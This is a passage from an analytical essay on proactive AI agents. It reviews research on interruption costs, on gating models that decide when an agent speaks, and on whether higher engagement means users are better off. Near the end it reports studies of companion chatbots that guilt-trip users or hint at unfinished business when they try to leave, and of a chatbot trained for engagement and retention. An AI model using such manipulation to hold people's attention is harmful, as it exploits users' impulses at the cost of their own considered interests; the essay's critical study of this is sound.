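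*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a later working paper, reports almost the reverse. Interruptions made tasks take longer but didn't affect stress, pressure or flow. The results may differ because people can respond to interruptions either by rushing or by taking longer. Mark, Gudith and Klocke gave their participants incentives to be quick, which would have encouraged rushing. A developer who measures only completion time or only stress could therefore miss the harm an agent causes.

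In all of these experiments, people had to deal with the interruption. Ruth can ignore her phone, but that may not help much. Benton Institute's *Push Notifications Are as Distracting as Phone Calls* describes an experiment by Stothart and colleagues in which more than 150 students took a standard test of sustained attention. Students who heard a notification did worse even if they didn't respond, and a short ping was as distracting as a ringing phone. They may have been wondering who was contacting them. A silent entry in a list would presumably be less distracting, because people wouldn't wonder about a message they didn't know they had.

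A single notification seems to disrupt people only briefly. A study reported in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) put the disruption at about seven seconds. The number of notifications people received, and how often they checked their phones, predicted their distraction better than their total screen time did. This suggests that a developer should worry more about how often an agent contacts someone than about how long each message takes to read.

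### Why the office figures are so much longer

In real offices, people take minutes to get back to work after an interruption. Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer activity of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks, 2,267 hours in total. Each person received about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour. After 41 per cent of the email alerts, they switched to their email within 15 seconds.

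They then took nine and a half minutes on average to return to anything they had left open. When they had gone straight to the email, they took another sixteen and a half minutes to settle back into the earlier work, which the researchers defined as staying in the program for more than 15 seconds. Absences were somewhat shorter after instant messages. After 27 per cent of all alerts, people took more than two hours from first returning to something they had left open to get back to what they were doing when the alert arrived.

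Not all of this time was lost. During the diversion, people opened nearly four emails a minute, compared with about one every two minutes beforehand, and they would have had to read many of those emails eventually. The study also can't show when they would have stopped working if no alert had come. Everyone interviewed said they regularly checked their email without being prompted.

Even so, people misjudged how the alerts affected them. They felt in control of when they switched tasks but were largely unaware of how long they stayed away. Two said that alerts seldom influenced them, but the logs showed that they had switched immediately several times. If an agent asks its users how many useless messages they would accept for one useful one, their answers may therefore be too high.

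The 23-minute figure also comes from offices. A UC Irvine web page summarizing a *Forbes* article credits Gloria Mark with discovering that it takes "over 23 minutes to fully regain focus" after an interruption. *Focus Interrupted*, by the office-furniture company Teknion, attributes the number to *The Cost of Interrupted Work*. That paper doesn't contain the number, and its participants got through their emails faster when a supervisor kept interrupting them.

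The number appears in a dissertation that Mark supervised, *The Nature of Managing Multiple Activities in the Workplace* (Gonzalez y Gonzalez, 2006). Gonzalez y Gonzalez observed 36 people at two technology companies in Southern California, recording what they did and for how long, then grouped their activities into "working spheres", roughly projects, and measured how long people took to resume one after an interruption. They resumed 82 per cent of interrupted stretches of work the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds.

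People worked on about two other things before returning to an interrupted project, so the 23 minutes measure how long they were away from it, not how long they took to regain concentration once they came back. If a developer stops writing code, helps a colleague for 20 minutes and then regains concentration immediately, the recorded time is still 20 minutes.

The average also doesn't represent a typical absence. The standard deviation, which measures how much the times varied, was almost 54 minutes, more than twice the average. That can happen only if a few absences are very long. For example, nine absences of 8 minutes and one of 160 minutes would also average about 23 minutes.

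In an interview with Gallup, Mark said that people interrupted themselves about 44 per cent of the time, so silencing their phones would have prevented only some of the interruptions. The 2005 paper from the same research puts the time away from a task at 29 minutes when people interrupted themselves and just under 23 when something external interrupted them.

Mark has described the 23-minute figure more carefully than most people who quote it. She told Gallup it was good news that workers resumed most tasks the same day, after an average of 23 minutes, "which I guess is not so long". Her slides for a talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008), list the same number under "Bad news". The delay could be either, depending on what people did before they returned to the task.

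### Fewer deliveries, or none

If much of the harm comes from the number and timing of alerts, a phone might reduce it by holding alerts and delivering them together. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, using an app that controlled when 237 people received notifications. They randomly assigned participants to get notifications as usual, in batches at predictable times, or not at all. Participants filled in a daily diary.

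People who got notifications three times a day felt more attentive, more productive and more in control of their phones than people who got them as usual. They also reported better moods and less stress. People who got no notifications saw few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out.

Participants who got their notifications in batches knew it, so those who expected a calmer day may have reported one. The researchers write in their post about the study, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, that they took no objective measures of learning, such as memory tests. The diaries are still good evidence about stress, which is largely a matter of how people feel, but weaker evidence about whether anyone got more done.

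The result for the group without notifications counts against keeping agents silent by default, though an agent's silence differs from a phone's. A person whose phone is silent knows that friends may be writing. Ruth won't feel left out if her agent withholds a restaurant suggestion. But if she relies on it to watch her inbox and never hears from it, she may start checking the inbox herself, which would defeat the purpose. Iqbal and Horvitz's participants kept their alerts on for a similar reason. They wanted to know what was coming in, even when they didn't plan to deal with it.

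### An interruption that might help

Most of these experiments used interruptions that were useless to the person. Bailey and Konstan's participants didn't own the shares, and one of the supervisor's questions was how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. The results are therefore fairly good evidence about the harm of false alarms, which is C in Horvitz's threshold, but much weaker evidence about messages people would welcome. In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An makes a related point about research from 1999 to 2017, which rigorously worked out the harm of interruptions but "had no capable actor" to do anything useful with the user's attention.

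Helpful interruptions may feel different. The office workers in the 2005 study welcomed interruptions about the project they were working on. One manager called these "interactions" and used "disruptions" only for those that pulled him onto other work. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris left the welcome kind out of their analysis, so their 25-minute average for returning to work covers only the interruptions most likely to do harm.

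The 2008 experiment tested whether the topic of an interruption makes a difference. In one batch of emails, the supervisor interrupted with questions about personnel, the same topic as the emails. In another, the questions were about unrelated matters such as the company party. People were about equally fast and equally stressed in both. However, even the personnel questions, such as how many employees were in that day, didn't help anyone answer an email. The experiment shows that an interruption on the same topic as someone's work can be as disruptive as an unrelated one, but it didn't test interruptions that do part of the work.

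When a coding assistant points out a bug in the line a programmer is writing, it can help with the task it interrupts. Most messages from a personal agent are unrelated to what the person is doing. A draft reply about Thursday's meeting is useful to Ruth, as is news of a refund or a higher internet bill, but she has to put her grant application out of her mind to deal with any of them. The older research should therefore apply quite well to such messages, although their benefits may still outweigh the disruption.

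An agent could shorten the diversion. If Ruth can approve a finished reply with one tap, she doesn't have to open her inbox, where a dozen other emails might keep her for the next nine minutes. She still has to check the draft, which takes longer if she can't tell what the agent got wrong. The agent may also write to her about things that nobody would have emailed her about. If it halves the length of each diversion but triples the number, she spends 50% more time on diversions than before.

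### Why waiting often beats both

The builders of proactive agents have a good case if we count only lost time. Fifty false alarms at seven seconds each would take about six minutes, and most people would gladly give up six minutes for a $300 refund. This calculation leaves out stress and any harm from expecting the next message, so it doesn't justify fifty false alarms. But it does make a strict rule of silence look too cautious, at least for an agent that regularly finds things worth $300.

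In the builders' best examples, the agent also rarely needs to interrupt anyone. A refund that Ruth can claim for another week is worth as much at lunch as at 10:41. If the agent holds the message until she reaches a task boundary or takes a break, she gets nearly all the benefit with less disruption. The evidence therefore favours Horvitz's position, particularly his advice to consider waiting for a better moment.

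An agent can't always wait for a break between tasks. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, the end of a task was never more than a few seconds away, but Ruth might write for two hours before she reaches a natural break, which is too long for anything urgent. The agent also has to recognise the break, which is harder when someone is thinking about a paragraph than when they have just pressed a button marked "finished".

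An experiment with an agent that finds useful things could settle much of the dispute. Mobile health researchers, An notes, already randomise when an app may contact someone and compare what happens next. A trial of a personal agent could randomly deliver a message at once, hold it until the next break between tasks, save it for a summary, or drop it. Only some of the messages would concern the work in hand. The researchers would need to record how soon people resumed their work, how good that work was, and the value of any help they received. They should also combine logs with diaries, as *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) did in a randomised trial of turning off notifications with 205 people.

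The trial would also have to give different people different overall rates of contact, perhaps one message a day for some and ten for others, because randomising moments alone wouldn't detect the effect of expecting interruptions. If that expectation makes people careless all morning, their work will suffer equally in the moments when the agent stays silent. The trial would also have to run long enough for the novelty to wear off.

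The builders would have a strong case if the people who got ten messages a day did equally good work, felt no more stressed than the others, and came out well ahead in refunds received and promises kept. If the lunchtime summary preserved most of those gains with less stress, an agent would have little reason to buzz Ruth's phone at 10:41 about anything that could wait until noon.

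## How well agents judge when help is wanted

Even an agent that holds its message until lunch has to judge correctly whether Ruth wants it. The builders need agents that can tell wanted help from unwanted help, because they assume that useful messages will make up for useless ones. People who follow Horvitz need a more exact judgment, because his rule compares the probability that she wants help with a threshold. If agents estimate that probability badly, their messages will bother people more than the builders expect, and Horvitz's rule will be unreliable in practice even though the formula is sound.

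### How a gate works

The part of an agent that decides whether to speak is often called a gate. It takes in signals such as what the user just did, which files or messages were involved and how long ago the last action was. It produces either a choice between speaking and staying silent or a probability that help is wanted. The agent speaks if that probability is above a threshold.

Clippy followed a fixed rule. Typing "Dear" and a name was enough to trigger an offer of help, with no estimate of how likely the user was to want it. A developer can instead ask a language model whether this is a good moment to help, or train a much smaller model on examples of moments when help was and wasn't needed.

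*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the last approach. Suppose someone opens a file called email_filter.py in a code editor. The researchers' system records the event and links it to the file, the editor, and earlier events involving either. A small model uses this network of links to estimate the probability that the event warrants help. It also scores items by how relevant they are to what the help should be about. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system runs a language model, which writes a suggestion using the recent history and the highest-scoring items.

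In Horvitz's terms, a threshold of 0.5 implies that an unwanted suggestion does as much harm as a wanted one does good. That may be about right for a line of text in a code editor, but 0.5 is far too low for sending an email in Ruth's name.

### A small model against a large one

Liu and colleagues found that their small gate predicted when help was required better than the language models they trained for the same job. Given one event that required help and one that didn't, the gate ranked the first higher about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best language model and 50 per cent for random guessing.

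The small gate was also much faster, taking 14 milliseconds per event on a laptop, compared with 162 and 1,157 for the two language models that answered yes or no. Speed matters because a gate has to run even when the agent says nothing. One desktop assistant checks every 15 seconds by default. A gate that runs on the user's own laptop can also rule out an interruption without sending anyone a record of what the user was doing.

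The language models in this contest had only 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that a small gate beats the best large models. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues let 14 language models decide for themselves when to make suggestions, then gave the same models the small gate and its list of relevant items. The average score rose from 61 to 74 out of 100, but GPT-5.4 gained only 3 points and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 6. Because the models received the gate and the list together, these gains can't be credited to better timing alone.

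Another of their tests suggests that timing contributed little. When they kept the list but called the language model after every event, the average score fell by only 3 points. It fell by almost 9 when they kept the gate but replaced the list with random items. At least on this test, information about what the user was working on apparently mattered more than timing.

The gate's probabilities also make Horvitz's rule hard to apply. On average they were 34 percentage points away from how often help was actually needed, and a standard correction reduced the gap only to 23. Ruth's threshold is 33 per cent, so if the gate estimates a 50 per cent chance that she wants a draft when the true chance is 27 per cent, the agent will write one when it shouldn't. Much of the error probably arises because the gate learned from examples in which 88 per cent of events came with a suggestion, whereas only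 about a quarter of the test events required one.

### What the benchmarks reward

These numbers come from ProactiveBench, a collection of computer activity, some of it simulated. Bui and Evangelopoulos describe it as 6,790 events labelled by people. A judge model trained on human judgements accepts or rejects each suggestion, and its decisions matched people's about 92 per cent of the time. A rejected suggestion counts as a false alarm, and silence when help was needed counts as a missed opportunity. The main score, F1, combines the share of suggestions that the judge accepts with the share of needs that the agent meets.

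Claude Opus 4.7 with the small gate did best in Liu and colleagues' comparison, scoring 80. It missed only 2 per cent of needs, but the judge rejected 32 per cent of its suggestions. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

An agent that makes frequent suggestions can score well on ProactiveBench because the annotations rule out every suggestion at only about 14 per cent of events. The small gate fired at roughly four events in five, which is more often than most people would want from an assistant, and it still raised the score of every model it was paired with.

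PROBE tests whether an agent can find a need that nobody has pointed out. The agent searches a store of someone's personal data, identifies a bottleneck, and chooses an action to resolve it. PROBE scores agents on both false interruptions and missed opportunities. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), which introduced PROBE, reports that most systems struggled greatly at all three stages. That result is more than a year old, which is a long time for this technology. The user's situation in PROBE also doesn't change, so the test can't show whether an agent waits when it should.

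Two newer tests come closer to everyday work. ProAgentBench draws on 28,000 events from 500 hours of Microsoft 365 sessions and treats when to help and how to help as separate questions. PARE Bench uses simulated users and covers 143 tasks in communication, scheduling, productivity and daily life, similar to those that companies advertise for personal agents. Bui and Evangelopoulos report that the best models completed about 42 per cent of the tasks.

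### When to join a conversation

In most of these tests, someone other than the user decides when help was wanted. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked the participants themselves. For its benchmark, PITCH, 89 people chatted in groups of two to four, planning a trip or event or discussing research. Afterwards, they wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as a note on cheaper restaurants. For each message, group members marked the ideal moment, the range of acceptable moments, or that it should never appear.

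The researchers then replayed the conversations to 15 models one turn at a time. At each turn, a model had to decide whether to post the message now, and it couldn't take a yes back. The results below average over all the models and their settings:

| | Matched someone's ideal turn | Fell within someone's acceptable range | Came before every acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
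| Lay people deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Models shown the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | Almost none |

The models could recognise a good moment to send a message once they had seen what came next, but in live conversations they sent messages too early. On average, their messages came about a quarter of the way through a conversation, whereas participants placed the same messages about halfway through. Only 1 per cent of the live messages came too late for everyone.

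Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives a clue to what went wrong. In 93 per cent of cases, the stated reason for speaking was that the message was relevant to the current turn. The reasoning explicitly addressed whether a later moment would be better in only about one case in 700, although Horvitz had advised designers in 1999 to consider waiting.

Lay people did better than the average model, but the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, beat them comfortably, matching an ideal turn 32.8 per cent of the time. The paper also gives the size of the lay group as 192 placements in one place and 331 in another, which weakens the comparison. The task is hard for anyone because people in the same conversation want different things. Even after participants had seen each other's choices, one participant's chosen moment was acceptable to another member of the group only 76 per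 cent of the time. An agent in a group chat will therefore annoy somebody fairly often, however good its judgement is.

PITCH mostly tests when an agent should speak, rather than whether it should speak at all. Participants rejected a message outright in only 44 of 1,091 judgements, which isn't surprising, since they or their companions had written the messages to be useful. An agent that writes its own messages will presumably produce many more unwanted ones.

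*FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where agents have to judge both. It uses recordings of people doing practical tasks, such as making coffee, while an instructor watched through a camera and talked to them. Annotators, mostly language models with people checking their work, marked which of the instructor's remarks were necessary and how long each would have stayed useful.

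Five AI systems then took the instructor's place. They were scored from 0 to 1 on giving necessary guidance correctly and on time without being asked. None reached 0.07, while the human instructors scored above 0.88. The human score is inflated because the researchers worked out the right moments from what those same instructors had done, but the gap is still large. When the researchers told Gemini 3.8 Live exactly when to speak, its score on one set of recordings rose from 0.06 to 0.26. Deciding when to speak was therefore a large part of its difficulty, but it still usually failed when told.

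Zhao and colleagues also compared two versions of their own agent. In the first, a language model decided directly whether to speak. In the second, it had to weigh specific evidence first. On the same recordings, the first version spoke unprompted 15 times a minute and the second 1.3 times. Only 2 per cent of the first version's unprompted remarks were appropriate, against 7 per cent of the second's. But the second version also gave less of the necessary guidance on time, scoring 0.05 against 0.12, so it avoided many false alarms partly by missing more opportunities to help.

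### Fifteen developers and ten players

A good score on a benchmark doesn't show that people at work will welcome an agent's help. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied how 15 professional programmers responded to such help over five working days. The researchers, two of whom work at JetBrains, added an assistant called ProAIDE to the company's code editor, Fleet. ProAIDE offered to improve code quality, and the programmers otherwise worked as usual.

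ProAIDE used three simple rules to decide when to appear. It offered a suggestion after a programmer committed code (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history), gave the editor's AI an ambiguous instruction, or turned down an edit the AI had proposed. The programmer could open, dismiss or ignore each suggestion.

Programmers received 229 offers of help. They opened 52 per cent of the 155 that followed a commit and 46 per cent of the 35 that followed an ambiguous instruction. They opened only 31 per cent of the 39 that followed a declined edit, and dismissed 62 per cent. One programmer compared the offers that followed declined edits to advertising.

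This fits the earlier evidence that interruptions do less harm at task boundaries, but the three situations differ in more than timing. A programmer who has just declined an edit may not want to hear from the AI again at any moment. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to offer the same suggestion at randomly chosen moments.

In the study, programmers took an average of 45.4 seconds to deal with a suggestion from ProAIDE, compared with 101.4 seconds for one they had requested. The researchers attribute the difference to how well ProAIDE's help fits the programmer's work. But timing ended only when someone accepted or copied a suggestion, so the averages exclude suggestions that programmers read and rejected. Also, 42 per cent of the requested suggestions were example snippets that the programmer had to adapt, compared with 15 per cent of ProAIDE's. Most of ProAIDE's could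 be applied directly, which should take less time regardless of who started the conversation.

The faster figure comes from only 33 sessions. Programmers opened roughly 109 of the 229 suggestions, so many that caught their interest probably still went unused. Only four of the 15 programmers called the suggestions reliable, although ten thought the assistant helped them finish tasks more quickly.

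The sample is the other reason for caution. Kuo and colleagues recruited from JetBrains' research panel and accepted only people who already used Fleet and used AI at least weekly. People who find AI assistants irritating would be unlikely to volunteer. The usage data came from 18 machines, and only eight were left by the fifth day. The rates stayed steady, but if the people who disliked the offers stopped using the tool, the rates for those who remained would not reflect that. With so few people, a handful who commit code often could account for much of the 52 per cent. The study is good evidence that some programmers welcome suggestions after a commit, but it is a poor basis for predicting how often Ruth would welcome them from an agent in her inbox.

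PEARL, the game assistant that commented on every new link, did almost nothing to judge whether players wanted help. Four players in ten objected to its interruptions, though one of them still valued the assistant overall. *Oops, Not Now* also compared PEARL with a tool that only displayed how other people had played. Average frustration was 57 out of 100 with PEARL and 43 with the display.

Three players found the advice generic or repetitive, so better timing wouldn't have satisfied everyone. Timing and content can also be hard to separate. One player received a comment about a piece they had already removed, so the advice was wrong only because it came late.

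Repeated failure seems to be a useful signal for when to offer help, but an agent would have to learn what failure means for each person and each kind of work. Most of the players wanted help only after failing repeatedly. One wanted to get stuck consistently before opening any tool, while another opened the tools out of curiosity. Most of the programmers didn't want more help from the AI after one of its edits had failed.

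### Why a good gate can still be mostly wrong

Suppose an agent checks 1,000 moments in Ruth's week, and she wants help at 50 of them. Its gate is much better than any in these studies. It catches 90 per cent of the moments when she wants help and raises a false alarm at only 10 per cent of the others.

The gate fires at 45 of the 50 moments when Ruth wants help and at 95 of the 950 when she doesn't, so about two in three of its 140 initiatives are unwanted. This happens even when the gate works properly, because Ruth so rarely wants help that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are wanted moments.

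The utilities from Ruth's earlier example show what this does to her. A wanted draft gains her 0.6 and an unwanted one costs her 0.3, and the last column compares each gate with an agent that never acts:

| Needs caught | False-alarm rate | Wanted initiatives | Unwanted initiatives | Net effect on Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | −1.5 |
| 100% | 10% | 50 | 95 | +1.5 |
| 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | +12.3 |
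| 90% | 2% | 45 | 19 | +21.3 |

The first gate leaves her slightly worse off than having no agent, and catching every need barely helps. A gate that misses four needs in ten but rarely raises a false alarm helps her far more than one that misses none, so a developer with limited time should work on reducing false alarms first.

How often people want help varies a great deal. In the recordings that Zhao and colleagues studied, instructors gave necessary guidance after 12.9 per cent of completed steps when people worked at their own pace, and after 65.9 per cent when the instructor led. If every unnecessary remark counted as unwanted, about 43 per cent of the interventions the 90 per cent gate let through would be unwanted in the first setting, and 5 per cent in the second. The same gate could annoy an experienced cook but greatly help a beginner.

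Benchmarks tend to include far more moments that call for help than ordinary life does. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests group collaboration with 3,244 cases, and the agent should speak in exactly half of them. This balance gives equal attention to both kinds of mistake. But with help wanted half the time, only one in ten of the 90 per cent gate's initiatives would be wrong, so it would look ready to sell.

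Frequent checking leads to more false alarms. An agent that checks every 15 seconds makes 1,920 checks in an eight-hour day. If its user wants help five times that day, a 10 per cent false-alarm rate means about 190 unwanted messages. The real number would be lower, because a sensible agent wouldn't repeat itself every 15 seconds, but an error rate that sounds small may still be intolerable.

The same arithmetic may partly explain why models in PITCH often spoke too early. If the first acceptable moment comes after 25 turns, a model has 25 chances to make that mistake. With a 2.5 per cent chance of error on each turn, it would speak too early 47 per cent of the time, close to the models' actual rate.

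### Where this leaves the dispute

These results support those who want agents to weigh the cost of interrupting. Current agents speak too early and too often when they judge for themselves, and the builders' general case for initiative depends on much better judgment. But the results also make Horvitz's rule less useful in practice, because a gate whose probabilities are off by 23 points can't apply a threshold of 33 per cent with much accuracy. Until gates improve, a developer could reasonably set the threshold higher than the formula recommends, or rely on simple triggers like a commit.

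The builders' refund example holds up fairly well because it requires so little guessing. They could win the wider argument by testing the agent on ordinary users, including people who didn't ask for a proactive agent. The test would have to sample moments when the agent stayed silent as well as those when it spoke, and ask users whether they had wanted help. If Ruth wants help at 5 per cent of moments and the gate catches 90 per cent of them, a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent would make about half of the agent's initiatives welcome, which is comfortably enough for drafts. For sending emails in her name, 90 per cent would have to be welcome, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent.

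## Whether higher engagement means that users are better off

Ruth's agent can't reliably tell when she wants help, but its maker can easily count how often she opens it. Suppose she opens it 20 times a week in September and 40 by December. People who build such agents would take this as a sign that she finds it useful, since she is free to ignore it. Their critics would say that it has become good at getting her attention. Both sides would have predicted the increase, so we can't tell from it alone who is right.

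For most products, it is natural to assume, as builders do, that higher engagement means users are better off. A café whose customers keep coming back is probably a good café. But people also repeat things they would rather not do, and a count of visits includes those.

### Chips and salad

A company that watches what people use and gives them more of it is in the position of a party host described by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the guest had been eating salad, refilling the bowl would probably have been right.

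Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model splits a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user looks through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item has a probability p, called its "moreishness", of appealing to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise, the considered self chooses whether to stay.

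While the considered self is interested, each item is worth v on average, but the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that the interest continues, so it lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Impulse then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing to them and still cost W each. This gives two formulas:

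- Items viewed: 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Net benefit to the user: (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose Ruth is looking through a feed of suggestions from her agent, with W at 1, v at 1.5 and q at 0.8. If impulse plays no part, she views five items and gains 0.5 from each. The company can then change the feed in different ways:

| Change to the feed | Items viewed per visit | Ruth's net benefit per visit |
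|---|---|---|
| No change (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Suggestions interest her for longer (q = 5/6) | 6 | 3.0 |
| Suggestions become moreish (p = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Suggestions become very moreish (p = 0.7) | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Suggestions become more moreish still (p = 0.75) | 0 | 0 |

Ruth views six items in both the second and the third row, so the company can't tell from her use whether it has raised her benefit to 3 or cut it to 1.5. In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away, so she stops opening the feed. A company that kept making its feed more moreish would therefore see use climb steadily until people suddenly quit. When only p changes, the feed that gets the most use gives its users no net benefit.

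Moreish items can also be good ones. If the suggestions that raise p to 0.5 also raise v to 2, Ruth views six items and gains 4. But if the company goes further and raises p to 0.8 and v to 2.3, she views nine items and her gain falls back to 2.5. As her use increases, her gain first rises and then falls, so higher use alone doesn't show that she is better off.

The company in the model wants only to benefit its users, but it goes wrong because it judges what they want by what they do. This makes the problem harder to fix than the one critics usually describe, in which a company contacts people more readily because it profits from the contact.

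The model proves that people can use a product more without being better off, but not how often this happens. It may also understate the harm agents can do. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered self decides whether to visit, so Ruth quits when visits stop being worth it. But an agent can start a visit by sending her a message that appeals to impulse, so she might keep opening a feed that she would never have chosen to open.

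### What people gave up when they used less

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment to estimate how much use is unwanted. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their time on social media, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. These participants cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the other participants, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit.

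Other participants could set daily time limits for themselves, and 89 per cent did. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, which suggests that they had been spending more time than they wanted to.

Using these results and an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems accounted for 31 per cent of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

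Some of these results also support the builders. The estimated harm from overuse was only $4.62 per person over three weeks. That is about $20 billion a year across all American users, while estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Among people paid to cut back, overall wellbeing rose by only 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction, and happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

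So people can waste a third of their time on a product and still be much better off for having it. But when a company boasts of growing use, the growth consists of extra minutes, which may be worth far less to users than average ones. In this experiment, people gave up many of these extra minutes and felt slightly better.

What people say they want differs from what they click on. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), researchers asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see each of about 20 tweets, then built each person a timeline from the ten they rated highest. In one version, when tweets were rated equally, the researchers ranked those hostile to political opponents lower. This version contained less angry, partisan and hostile material than Twitter's own timeline, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement. It also matched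 people's stated wishes as well as the version without the tie-break.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with Facebook posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) quotes the passage.

### Fewer notifications and more use a year later

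An experiment on Facebook notifications comes closer to what a proactive agent does. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook sent some people only relevant notifications. They spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the comparison group. The paper doesn't give the size of either effect.

Most companies run experiments for two weeks or less. A team that had stopped this one by then might well have concluded that the extra notifications were good for the product and kept sending them.

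This result partly favours the builders, because it suggests that a company can profit from restraint if it waits long enough. It is weaker evidence that users were better off. The filter presumably spared them some useless interruptions, but the measured outcome was time on Facebook, and Allcott and colleagues found that much of the time people spend there is unwanted.

Reversals of this kind also seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 experts, most from large platforms, who largely agreed that short and long experiments usually find effects in the same direction. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. The main exceptions were changes to pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from games, and changes to the quality or relevance of what people see. Unrequested messages from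 an agent could easily belong to the last group.

Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app that signal something new, for more than a year. They raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first and by 2.5 per cent later. The effect shrank but never reversed, so a prompt can keep bringing people back for a long time. Pinterest's figures don't show whether those people were glad to be back.

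Meta (2022) describes another problem with click rates. Instagram had been sending a daily summary of friends' stories to people who were likely to tap on it, but many of them used the app so much that they would have seen the stories anyway. Meta then withheld half of the summaries at random and used the results to predict who would become more active if they received one. This let it send substantially fewer summaries with no decline in engagement.

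An agent's acceptance rate could mislead its maker in the same way. If Ruth always checks her calendar at noon, a message at 11:55 about a clash on Thursday will get a quick response but make almost no difference. Meta's method would detect this, but it still counts notifications as valuable if they make someone more active, whether or not the activity benefits that person.

Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* comes closer to addressing whether users benefit. It describes separate predictions of how likely someone is to want a notification and how likely they are to open the app after getting it. But the signals it lists for estimating what someone wants include how many similar notifications they have clicked and how long they have been away from Facebook. These are mostly records of what people did, so Meta is still largely using engagement to estimate what they want.

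### Chatbots that are slow to say goodbye

Chatbot makers have also trained directly for return visits. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from the companion app maker Chai Research, describes training a model on signs of engagement in earlier conversations to score a chatbot's possible replies. The chatbot then rejected low-scoring replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer, and retention rose by more than 30 per cent. The chatbot was tiny by 2026 standards, but the method doesn't depend on its size.

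Two years later, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps, including Chai, respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

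Five of the apps gave such replies 37.4 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth, a mental health app called Flourish, gave none. Chai had the lowest rate of the five despite its history of training for retention, so such a history is a poor guide to this behaviour. The audit also can't establish that anyone designed the replies, since a chatbot playing a character might learn clinginess from fiction.

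De Freitas and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Participants could then leave or keep talking. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for those whose companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went.

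A log would record the higher engagement as a large success, but enjoyment didn't explain any of it. People kept talking after the hint because they were curious, and some answered the pushier replies because they were angry. In a sample of people who kept talking after a manipulative reply, three in four said again that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it.

The builders argue that people will abandon a product that treats them badly. A further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues supports this for the crudest tactics. They showed each of 1,137 people one of these farewells and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after "Please don't leave, I need you!" and 74 when the companion pretended to grab the user's arm. But it was 43 after the hint about one more thing, which was not significantly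 different from the neutral farewell, although people recognised the hint as more manipulative.

The tactic that held people longest did not measurably make them want to quit. These participants only imagined the exchange, and losing a minute and a half is a minor harm. But an agent could use the same tactic by sending a notification like "I noticed something about Thursday" so that a user opens the app to find out what it noticed.

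### Weeks with a chatbot and weeks without one

No study cited here measures the long-term welfare of people who use a general proactive agent. The closest evidence comes from studies of chatbots that mostly wait for users to write first.

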